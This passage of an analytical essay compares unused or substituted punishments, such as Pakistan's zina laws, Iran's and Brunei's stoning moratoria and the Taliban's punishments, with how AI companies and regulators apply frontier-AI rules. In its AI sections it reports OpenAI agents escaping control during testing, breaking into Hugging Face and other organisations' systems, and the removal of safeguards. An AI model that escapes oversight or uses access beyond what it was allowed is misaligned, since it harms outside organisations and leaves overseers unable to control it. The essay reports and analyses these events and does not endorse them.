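Nobody can tell how many of the other 95 per cent broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does that. An employer without an audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because a missing document doesn't show whether the employer complied. Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly, since a published audit with bad results could help a rejected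 applicant sue for discrimination.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed sixteen people who worked with the new audits or studied them. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software makers and employers had filled in the definitions themselves.

New York State's Comptroller then published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints, and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about the law, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed thirty-two companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least seventeen possible violations.

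This comparison is more useful than either number alone because two groups of officials counted violations among the same companies, so the difference between their counts comes from how they looked. The auditors called their findings potential violations, and some may be lawful. Even so, two complaints in a city with millions of workers is very weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often cannot know that software rejected them, and those who do know may fail to reach the department.

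### When AI companies applied their own rules

Companies have applied some of their safety frameworks in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, including filters to stop it from helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and tighter protection of its weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for such weapons, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had. The company still judged the evidence itself, and the safeguards did not stop the release.

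OpenAI reached a higher threshold in August 2026. Its tests of Astra, a model still in development, showed such a large advance in hacking ability that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

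OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it was pausing the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, while other work could continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule is debatable. On 7 August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the standards. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as the pause. But if a company can end a halt by writing its own standards, it can make the halt as short as it likes. It is fairest to count the episode as a use of the rule that fell short of the full stop a reader of the framework might have expected.

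The pause does seem to have slowed OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for better security. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but OpenAI had little to gain from inventing delays while it was preparing to sell a new model.

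That month OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. This pause is easy to confuse with the one on Astra's workloads, partly because OpenAI first attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. *Path to Astra* (2026) later said that the two-week pause had followed the breach and included some of Astra's training. OpenAI presented the pause as a decision to meet higher standards, and said it needed an approach that went further than its current framework. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

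On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. During testing, the model had discovered two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. In the same announcement, less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out the danger, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release.

Later in September OpenAI decided not to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", referring to its own standard for alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI described the decision as its own choice, and nobody outside the company could have said in advance what result the model needed. The framework may still have been relevant,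 because it requires evidence that safeguards will hold when a model with High or Critical abilities tends to undermine them.

In November Anthropic said that it had reached the threshold in its policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company had again needed to judge uncertain evidence to apply a written rule. METR, which had seen internal data, said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. If METR is right, the company may have reached the threshold some time before it said so.

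| Date | What the company did | Did a written rule require it? | What the company decided for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Whether its tests could rule out the danger |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work on Astra | Yes, though the text could support a fuller halt | Which work to pause and what security was enough |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | No | Whether to pause at all, and for how long |
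| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not | What standard the model had to meet |
| November 2026 | Anthropic declared that it had reached its AI research threshold | Yes | How much acceleration to expect |

A voluntary halt shows that a company's leaders are willing to accept a delay, at least under the conditions at the time. It is weaker evidence of whether they would obey a rule they disagreed with. The best evidence of that would be a case in which the rule clearly required a halt and the leaders stopped even though they wanted to go ahead. None of the five cases is known to fit that description. The voluntary halts still matter, though. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had jobs and procedures partly because OpenAI had adopted a framework, and a company without one might not have noticed the problem.

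A company that has accepted costly rules may also want its competitors to accept them. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, thinks such requirements could protect large developers from smaller rivals but may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

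### Occasions that nobody announces

A company can look responsible by announcing that it paused a model, but no company announces that its staff discussed a pause and decided against it. The five cases above therefore give us a count of uses but not of the occasions when a rule could have been used, which is the reverse of the problem with Pakistan's zero. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became public only because a watchdog compared OpenAI's framework with the model's safety report, and most decisions leave less evidence than that.

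When a rule has had few occasions for use, a perfect record is as weak as evidence as an empty one. As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI has had one occasion to apply its rule for Critical models and has applied it once. Even if it applied the rule only 5 per cent of the time, there would be a one in twenty chance of that record. Ten uses on ten occasions would be much stronger evidence, since a company that applied its rule three times in four would have only about a 6 per cent chance of applying it all ten times.

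Independent investigators with inside access could count the occasions when a rule could have been used, but so far companies have decided what they may see. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, the company limited them to eighteen days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore report a great deal about what the agents did but very little about how many warnings the company passed over.

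Laws on frontier AI are mostly too recent for anyone to count their use. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so the lack of enforcement before then is no evidence of how willing it is to act. SB 53 is a little older. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it, and that none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident when it was passed. Companies have since disclosed several more cases of AI agents entering other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. The law has therefore had several occasions to be used on the broad count, but may have had none on the narrow count.

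Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, but from January 2027 the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of them each year. That will give outsiders their first official count of reports. To learn how many incidents companies decided not to report, they will still need other sources, such as the companies' own disclosures and complaints from the organisations that the agents attacked.

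## Looking for lesser rules used in its place

Pakistan has never stoned anyone under its 1979 ordinances, but its police have jailed thousands of people accused of zina (extramarital sex). They could do so because the law also contained a lesser offence that was much easier to prove. Counting only stonings would suggest that the law had hardly affected anyone. When a rule is unused, it is therefore worth finding out what officials do about the same conduct instead, and which rule they use.

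### Convicting without the hadd proof

Pakistan's Zina Ordinance set two levels of punishment for the same act. The hadd penalty of stoning or a hundred lashes required four eyewitnesses or a confession. Without either, the court could still impose ta'zir, a lesser punishment of up to ten years in prison, if other evidence proved the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Ordinary evidence was enough, including medical reports and the circumstances in which people had found the couple.

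The penal code that Pakistan inherited from the British already covered adultery, but narrowly. Courts could imprison only the man, for up to five years, and only the woman's husband could bring the complaint. The ordinance made both partners offenders, whether or not either was married. Anyone could accuse them, the police could arrest them without waiting for a complaint, and they had no right to bail. The accuser could not drop the charge, even if the families had made peace. A woman could therefore spend months or years in jail before a court acquitted her.

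Classical law discouraged such accusations by threatening the accuser with eighty lashes. Pakistan enacted that penalty in a separate ordinance, but excused accusers who had acted in good faith and for the public good. Abbasi finds no basis for this defence in classical Islamic law and traces it to the British penal code. An acquitted woman also had to start a new case and prove that her accuser meant to harm her reputation. Few people tried, and only 12 per cent of these prosecutions ended in a conviction. The drafters kept the classical penalty for zina but removed much of what protected people from the charge.

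### Safia Bibi

The ordinance defined rape as a form of zina without consent. A woman who reported a rape was also telling the police that she had had sex outside marriage, so if the court did not believe she had been forced, she could become the defendant.

Safia Bibi worked as a servant in a landowner's house in Punjab. She became pregnant and said that her employer's son had raped her. In 1983 a trial court acquitted him for lack of evidence and convicted her of zina, using her pregnancy as proof. The judge sentenced her to three years in prison, fifteen lashes and a fine of 1,000 rupees, saying he had been lenient because she was young and nearly blind. Women's groups protested, and the case drew attention abroad. The Federal Shariat Court took up the case on its own initiative and overturned the conviction.

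The higher courts then established that a woman who says she was raped cannot be guilty of consensual sex, however late she says it, and that pregnancy alone proves nothing against her. But Abbasi found that trial judges did not follow these rulings. In a later case, Gul Hamida told nobody that two men had raped her until she was visibly pregnant. The trial judge took her delay and her pregnancy as signs of consent, acquitted the men and convicted her. The Shariat Court freed her and called his reasoning "highly unjust and cruel".

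The appeal judges themselves often changed rape convictions to zina, though usually to reduce the man's sentence. A trial court convicted a man of raping Mulko, an eleven-year-old girl whom he had gagged and dragged into a maize field. The Shariat Court thought she might have consented and convicted him of the lesser offence of zina instead. It could do this because the ordinance had dropped the old rule that a girl under fourteen cannot legally consent. In such cases the courts did not usually prosecute the girl or woman, but the judgment recorded that she had taken part in a crime.

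Nobody has a reliable count of the women jailed under the ordinance. By one widely repeated count, Pakistan had 70 women in prison in 1979 and 6,000 in 1988, but that includes every kind of charge. Human Rights Watch estimated in the early 1990s that about 2,000 women were in jail under the Hudood Ordinances. In July 2006, when President Musharraf made women accused of zina and other lesser offences eligible for bail, news reports said about 1,300 were expected to benefit. The last two figures each count women at a single moment, so the number who passed through jail over twenty-seven years must be several times larger. None of these figures shows how many of the women had first gone to the police to report a rape.

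### Blaming the law or the people who used it

Charles Kennedy, who studied the Shariat Court's early appeals, found that 88 per cent of its cases under the ordinances concerned zina. He thought parents and husbands were using the charge to control disobedient daughters and wives, and he blamed the inequality of Pakistani society for this, not the law or the courts. He also noted that most of those convicted were men. Shahnaz Khan, who studied the women in prison, also mainly blamed society. She found that employers used the threat of a charge to keep young female workers docile, and that wealthy families got their daughters out of jail quickly while poor women stayed there.

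Religious scholars who defended the ordinance also blamed its misuse, but they concluded that the state should apply it more strictly. Muhammad Taqi Usmani said that in his long career as a judge he had never seen a court punish a woman merely because she could not produce four witnesses to her rape. That may well be true, but the trial judge convicted Safia Bibi of the lesser offence by treating her pregnancy as evidence, not because she lacked witnesses. Many such cases would never have reached Usmani's bench.

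Abbasi argues that the text of the law was itself a cause. Families wanted to control their daughters before 1979 too, but they could not have them arrested for having sex. The timing supports him. Recorded sexual offences rose sharply after the ordinance came into force, and zina cases fell after parliament narrowed it in 2006. Part of that fall was automatic, because people could no longer be charged with the offences parliament had removed. Attitudes to women probably also changed over those decades, but they are unlikely to have changed abruptly in both 1979 and 2006. While Kennedy explains why people made accusations, Abbasi explains why those accusations put women in jail, which was the only part parliament could change quickly.

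The stoning penalty also protected the lesser offences, which put many people in prison, even though it had never been carried out itself. Most of the lesser offences came almost word for word from the British code of 1860, but they were part of an ordinance named after God's fixed penalties. Its defenders treated the whole text as divine law, which helped to keep it unchanged for a quarter of a century.

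### Ottoman fines and the stoning of 1680

Ottoman sultans dealt with zina in a similar way centuries earlier. Their judges recognised stoning as the penalty for married offenders, but the sultans also issued their own criminal codes. The code from Suleiman the Magnificent's reign in the sixteenth century set fines for offenders who did not receive the hadd penalty. A married Muslim man who owned at least 1,000 akçe, the silver coin of the time, had to pay 300. A very poor one paid 40 or 50, and unmarried people paid less than married ones. Local governors and landholders collected such fines as part of their income, which gave them a reason to pursue cases that they would not have had if the penalty were stoning.

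Only one stoning for adultery is known from Ottoman Istanbul. In 1680 a judge condemned a Muslim woman whose neighbours had accused her of an affair with a Jewish man. The historian Marc Baer describes the case in *Death in the Hippodrome* (2011). Executioners stoned her in the city's old chariot-racing ground while Sultan Mehmed IV watched, and they beheaded the man, who had converted to Islam. Ottoman chroniclers disapproved and treated the event as unheard of. Baer links the stoning to the sultan's public piety and his support for conversion to Islam.

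The fines had given officials an easier way to punish zina for well over a century, and officials went back to fining people afterwards. But the harsher penalty had remained valid law all that time, so it could be used once a judge and a sultan were willing.

### Older laws against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials decided that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta then looked for other laws to apply. In September the California Department of Justice announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of the month it subpoenaed OpenAI. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta told a business conference on 30 September that the matter was "all hands on deck" for his office. He had sued by mid-November.

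He had several rules to choose from, and only SB 53 was written for frontier AI.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What someone has to show | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | For example, an unreported critical safety incident or a breach of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Up to $2,500 per violation, and a court order |
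| California's public nuisance law | Anyone | A danger or serious interference that affects many people | An order to end it |
| 2025 agreement with California | OpenAI only | A broken term of the agreement | A court ruling, with no penalty fixed in advance |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | An unfair or deceptive practice | Usually an order first, then fines if the company breaks it |

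Under the Unfair Competition Law, what OpenAI told people matters as much as what its agents did. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Misleading assurances could be enough to win this claim, while the nuisance claim depends more directly on the danger to the public.

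The 2025 agreement is a more unusual tool. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general supervises charities, so OpenAI wanted to be sure he would not object when it reorganised its business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations.

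These promises cover more conduct than SB 53's reporting rule because they apply to safety decisions whether or not anything has gone wrong. However, they do not list any incidents that OpenAI must report, and they are hard to check from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, could not find out whether the safety committee had known about the earlier escapes, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee has used its powers, though. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

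Other officials have turned to general laws. According to Barmann, Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. After the breach, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition complains that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not released the model to anyone. It had escaped during a test. The mistake is easy to make because consumer law mostly deals with products that companies sell, but a rule about releases would not cover an escape during testing.

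The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers across the United States, opened its own inquiry in the summer. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports at the end of September that it was likely to escalate. In October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. That definition is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI test, but Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, not a customer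 whom OpenAI had misled, so the commission may find it hard to apply its power to this case.

### A weaker framework that the law enforces

A company can also write the lesser rule itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older and stricter Preparedness Framework. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the newer document leaves out the duty to halt development at a critical level of danger. The newer document also applies largely to models used outside the company, whereas the older one covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. In the campaign's reading, the newer document is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53 if the company breaks it.

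Like the Zina Ordinance, this arrangement combines a severe rule that attracts attention with a milder one that officials can enforce. The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI did apply some of the severe rule when it paused some work on Astra in August, though it chose to do so. The newer document is the better starting point for a reader who wants to know what California can require of OpenAI.

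### What officials gain and lose by substituting

The older laws let Bonta act without waiting for legislators to amend SB 53, by which time another escape might have happened. A substitute can also be stronger than the original rule. If SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have owed the state only a short report. In the nuisance and unfair competition suit, a judge could order the company to change how it tests its models. In Pakistan, by contrast, the substitute carried a lighter penalty than the original but reached far more people.

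The public has also learned more from the suit than it would have from a report. Reports under SB 53 go only to the state, as KQED noted, whereas the complaint is public. The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from the complaint, which also describes attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. But the complaint came more than four months after the breach, while SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report. Publication also depended on Bonta's decision to sue, and the figure might not have become public if he had settled quietly.

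Substitution can also teach people the wrong lesson. American prosecutors could not convict the gangster Al Capone of his violent crimes, so in 1931 they convicted him of tax evasion. The law professors Daniel Richman and William Stuntz argue in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005) that such cases send a confused message, because other criminals learn to file their tax returns and voters cannot tell how well the government is fighting violence. A deception case against an AI company carries a similar risk. If the company gets into trouble for promising careful testing that it did not do, its competitors can protect themselves by testing more carefully or by promising less, which is much cheaper. The nuisance claim does not have this weakness, because a company cannot make a dangerous test safe by keeping quiet about it.

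Developers also can no longer know in advance what the law requires. SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow, but a company's lawyers can read it and tell engineers what to report. The words "unfair" and "nuisance" give engineers very little guidance. OpenAI's complaint that Bonta has singled it out has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems. The scale of the Hugging Face attack is a good reason to start with OpenAI, but neither law specifies how serious an escape must be before the state sues.

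Courts can supply the missing detail over time. For about two decades the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to make companies protect customers' data, mostly through settlements that other companies then study. But in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory whose patient files had leaked. The order required a "reasonable" security programme, which the judges held was too vague to enforce. If California wins, its order against OpenAI will need to be more exact, for instance about which networks an agent under test may reach and who must watch it. A judge would then write, for one company, the kind of safety standard that legislators left out of SB 53.

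## Checking whether the rule has been suspended, and whether suspension lasts

Officials who have an easier rule to use can leave a harsher one unused without announcing anything. Sometimes they also declare that they will not apply the harsher rule for now. Someone who reads only the statute will miss this change, but the announcement does not guarantee that the suspension will last. Iranian officials stoned at least six people after the head of the judiciary had called a halt to stoning.

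### Why officials suspend a rule they could repeal

Legislators who want to repeal a law usually have to propose a bill, defend it in public and vote for it under their own names. An official may need only a letter or a speech to suspend one, and can then tell critics that nobody will suffer the penalty and supporters that the law has not changed.

In June 2009, an Iranian parliamentary committee wanted to leave stoning out of a new penal code. Its spokesman, Amin Hossein Rahimi, told the newspaper Khabar that the penalty had badly hurt Iran's standing abroad. He complained that Saudi Arabia stoned people more often but escaped criticism because its penalty was not in a written code. Another member, Mohammad Dehghan, said nobody had the right to abolish a punishment set by God, and he agreed when the interviewer asked whether the committee had merely moved stoning from one source of law to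 another. Both interviews are in the appendices to *Table of juvenile death penalty provisions in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

Under that draft, judges would have looked up the punishment for adultery in religious sources. Nayyeri (2011), in *The Question of "Stoning to Death" in the New Penal Code*, warned Iranians who were already celebrating abolition that two other articles of the draft still mentioned stoning. The Guardian Council later had the penalty put back.

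An official may have better reasons for suspending a rule, such as thinking it unjust but lacking the power to repeal it, or needing time to prepare to apply it. The announcement rarely shows which reason matters most, but later events may. If nobody does the preparation, for example, needing time was probably not the main reason.

### Iran's halt of 2002

Ayatollah Mahmoud Hashemi Shahroudi, who headed Iran's judiciary from 1999 to 2009, told judges in December 2002 to stop ordering stonings. The European Union was then opening human rights talks with Iran. His directive did not change the penal code, which still required judges to sentence convicted married adulterers to stoning. Less than a year later, Shahroudi issued regulations for carrying out death sentences, including two articles on stoning.

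He had issued a stricter directive before. In November 2001, he complained that judges were ignoring his rules on requests for pardon and ordered court officials to report violations to the judges' disciplinary tribunal. Judges who ignored the halt on stoning seem to have faced no such measure.

No stonings came to light for more than three years. Then they resumed.

| Date | Place | Whom officials stoned | How it became known |
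|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Cemetery in Mashhad | Mahbubeh M. and Abbas H. | A journalist investigated a rumour |
| 5 July 2007 | Village near Qazvin | Ja'far Kiani | The authorities confirmed it |
| About 26 December 2008 | Mashhad | Houshang Khodadadeh and an unidentified man | The judiciary's spokesman confirmed it in January |
| 5 March 2009 | Prison in Rasht | Vali Azad | The spokesman confirmed it in May |

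These cases come from Iran Human Rights' *At least 7 stonings implemented by the Iranian Authorities* (2010) and Amnesty International's December 2010 briefing, *Iran*. Iran Human Rights counts seven people, one more than Amnesty's six, because it includes an Afghan man who pulled himself out of the pit in Mashhad and survived.

Officials hid the first of these stonings. A local newspaper reported only an execution, and when the journalist Asieh Amini asked court officials in Mashhad about a stoning, they wanted to know how she had found out. The coroner recorded that Mahbubeh M. died of a brain haemorrhage caused by a blunt object. Amini needed fourteen months to work out what had happened, so other stonings from this period may never have been discovered.

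In August 2008 the judiciary's spokesman, Ali Reza Jamshidi, announced that stonings had stopped. Amnesty International UK warned that this could be a "hollow promise", and less than five months later officials stoned the two men in Mashhad. According to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2009), Jamshidi then said that the 2002 directive had no legal weight and that judges were free to ignore it.

The halt may still have saved lives. Amnesty documented at least 77 stonings between 1979 and 2010. Seventy-one took place in the nearly 24 years before the directive (about three a year) and six in the eight years after it (fewer than one a year). Stonings might have become rarer anyway, but the drop suggests that many judges followed the directive even though nobody forced them to.

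Pressure on the authorities grew after 2006, when Iranian lawyers and journalists founded the Stop Stoning Forever campaign. By the end of 2010 at least thirteen women and two men had escaped stoning. Their lawyers had some success with religious arguments, including rulings from senior clerics. A court condemned Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani in 2006. Her case became known around the world in 2010, and the authorities released her in 2014. Several of the campaign's leaders had to flee the country.

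People spared stoning could still be sentenced to death by another method. In August 2010, at the height of the protests over Ashtiani, a provincial court sentenced Maryam Ghorbanzadeh to stoning and changed the sentence to hanging in the same verdict. It cited the judiciary's general policy of replacing stoning with other methods of execution.

The 2013 code kept stoning but made such replacements lawful where a stoning is "not possible". An earlier draft had allowed them when a stoning would harm the political system. AFP noted, in a report carried in Hands Off Cain's *Iran Amends Law on Stoning for Adultery*, that the final text does not explain what makes a stoning impossible. The vague wording lets officials avoid a stoning for political reasons without admitting it.

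Impact Iran, a coalition of human rights groups, wrote in 2020 or later that it knew of no reported stonings after 2009. If stonings had continued at the same rate as in the years after the directive, there would have been about eight more by 2020, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Secrecy could explain some of it, since officials hid the stoning of May 2006. But the judiciary has not given up the penalty. In June 2019 its head issued detailed instructions for carrying out death sentences, including stonings.

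### Brunei's moratorium

Brunei's law punishing extramarital sex and anal sex with death by stoning took effect on 3 April 2019. The same code prescribed amputation for theft and forty lashes for sex between women. George Clooney, Elton John and other celebrities urged a boycott of luxury hotels owned by Brunei's investment agency (Chappell, 2019, *Brunei won't enforce death-by-stoning law for gay sex, sultan says*). Patricia Scotland, who led the Commonwealth, of which Brunei is a member, pressed the government to reconsider both before and after the law took effect (The Commonwealth, 2019, *Secretary-General welcomes Brunei death penalty moratorium*).

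On 5 May the Sultan said in a televised speech that Brunei had observed a de facto moratorium on executions for more than two decades and would apply it to the new code too. He blamed "misperceptions" for the criticism and predicted that the law's merit would become evident. Brunei had not executed anyone since 1957, according to The Jakarta Post's *Brunei says it won't enforce gay death penalty after backlash* (2019). The Sultan was therefore extending a long-standing practice, which was much easier than stopping executions that were already under way.

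There is no report that the Sultan has lifted the moratorium or that Brunei has executed anyone since. But the stoning provision is still law, and courts can still sentence people under it. The moratorium covers only executions, so it does not protect anyone from amputation or whipping. Human Rights Watch (2019) asked him to repeal the code and pointed out that he holds absolute power. He could end the moratorium with another speech. He turned eighty in July 2026, and his successor could also end it.

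### The Taliban's return to stoning

The Taliban stoned people in public when they first governed Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001. After they lost power, Afghan judges rarely imposed hudud punishments, but this did not protect people in the areas the Taliban still held, where they kept their own courts. UNAMA (2023), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, documented at least 182 punishments by these courts and other Taliban authorities between 2010 and 2021, which killed 213 people.

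The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 but did not immediately bring back the full range of punishments. Human Rights Watch's *Corporal Punishment on the Rise in Afghanistan* (2023) reports that the UN mission documented eighteen cases of corporal punishment up to November 2022, all lashings. That month the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, told judges to apply hudud punishments. Over the next six months the authorities flogged 334 people in public, by the mission's count.

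In May 2023 the Taliban's deputy chief justice, Abdul Malik Haqqani, said that the Supreme Court had issued 175 verdicts of retribution since the takeover, including 37 stonings. LatestLY's *UN urges Afghanistan's Taliban to end floggings, executions* explains that such verdicts let a victim or the victim's family punish or forgive the offender. But in Islamic law nobody has a private right to demand or forgive the hadd penalty for zina (extramarital sex), so it is hard to tell what Haqqani was counting. In 2024 the Taliban again pledged to use stoning as well as flogging. Kumar (2026) revisited that threat in *Whatever happened to the Taliban threat*.

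It is much less clear how many stonings have taken place. Amu TV's *UN finds ‘significant increase’ in judicial corporal punishment under Taliban rule* reports that stoning was among the punishments the mission had documented since August 2021. Clark, in *Lashing, Beating, Stoning*, notes that police and other officials often punished people without trial, which may explain these stonings. Nobody seems to have confirmed a stoning ordered by a court. The Taliban have publicly shot convicted murderers since December 2022, so they are willing to kill people in public. Perhaps their judges find it hard to meet the conditions for stoning, or their leaders fear the reaction abroad. An announcement that a rule will be used again needs as much checking as an announcement that it won't be.

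### Muslim scholars on suspension

In 2003 Nicolas Sarkozy, then France's interior minister, challenged the Swiss academic Tariq Ramadan in a televised debate to condemn stoning. Ramadan proposed a moratorium instead. In 2005 he published a formal call for one, which IslamiCity's *Moratorium on Death Penalty* reproduces. He asked all Muslim-majority countries to immediately halt corporal punishment, stoning and the death penalty. Scholars would then debate what the scriptures say about these punishments, what conditions they set, and whether any present-day society could meet them.

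Ramadan wrote that most scholars describe the hudud as "almost never applicable". He thought this phrase let them avoid contradicting scripture or angering the public, while courts went on punishing people, nearly all of them women or poor. He thought a punishment that produces injustice goes against the purpose of the law even when it follows the text. He cited the caliph Umar, who stopped amputating the hands of thieves during a famine because hungry people were stealing to survive.

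Ali Gomaa, then Grand Mufti of Egypt, replied that no moratorium was needed because the law already severely restricts the punishments. He said that Egypt had not applied any of them for over a thousand years, and that this was how the law was meant to work. Jurists who share his approach say that Umar was applying the ordinary rules, not suspending them, when he withheld the penalty for theft during the famine. They think he found that the famine created doubt about the thieves' guilt, and under those rules such doubt ruled out the penalty.

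Both men wanted the punishments to stop, as the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl observed. But their methods have different weaknesses. Gomaa relies on judges to respect the conditions, but trial judges in Nigeria and Sudan have sentenced women to stoning in trials that appeal courts later found defective. Ramadan's moratorium would protect people from such judges, but a ruler would have to declare it and could withdraw it.

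Mitiche (2025), in *A Decolonial Critique of the Maqāṣid-Based Approach to Sharīʿa*, argues that Ramadan's proposed moratorium on hudud targets the wrong punishments. Saudi courts tried 659 people for zina in 1982–1983 and imposed the hadd penalty on none of them. Of Iran's 834 executions in 2023, only one was for zina. Mitiche classes more than half of the 834 as ta'zir (punishment left to the state or the judge), mostly for drug offences, which a moratorium on hudud would not affect. He suspects that reformers concentrate on hudud because these punishments offend Western observers, and he faults them for ignoring prison, the likely replacement. Pakistan's record supports this last criticism, since the country stoned nobody but jailed thousands of people accused of zina.

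Mitiche also fears that a formal suspension would weaken the moral lesson of the penalties, which he thinks depends on a real threat of enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with his own evidence that there is almost no such threat. His comparison with other executions is also little help to the few people who do face stoning. Ramadan's call covered the whole death penalty, so it would have applied to many of the ta'zir executions that Mitiche accuses reformers of neglecting.

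How many of Iran's executions a moratorium on hudud punishments would stop depends on which offences count as hudud. Borhani and Radmand (2025), in *An Intrinsic Sharīʿa-Based Approach to Reducing Ḥudūd Capital Punishments in Iran*, write that most of the country's executions rest on hudud, whereas Mitiche puts the share at about a tenth. They appear to disagree mainly about drug cases. Iran has often justified executions for drug trafficking by treating it as "corruption on earth", a broad offence that its code lists among the hudud.

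The Journal of Islamic Law's introduction to the debate divides scholars into those who would keep the punishments, reduce them or abolish them. Defenders say the punishments deter crime, protect the community's values and purify the offender. Some also believe that applying them affirms God's authority over the law, whatever the results. Evidence that a punishment fails to deter crime might persuade someone who defends it as a deterrent, but it is irrelevant to the belief that applying the punishment affirms God's authority.

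Borhani and Radmand want to reduce executions without leaving Islamic law. They argue that when qualified jurists disagree about whether an offence deserves death, legislators should always enact the opinion that spares the offender. If all the jurists prescribe death but disagree about the conditions, legislators should choose the strictest conditions. Iran did something similar in 2013 when it narrowed the death penalty for one of the partners in sex between men. This approach would change the text of the law, so the next head of the judiciary could not undo it with a letter. But the method can do little where jurists agree, and most of them accept stoning.

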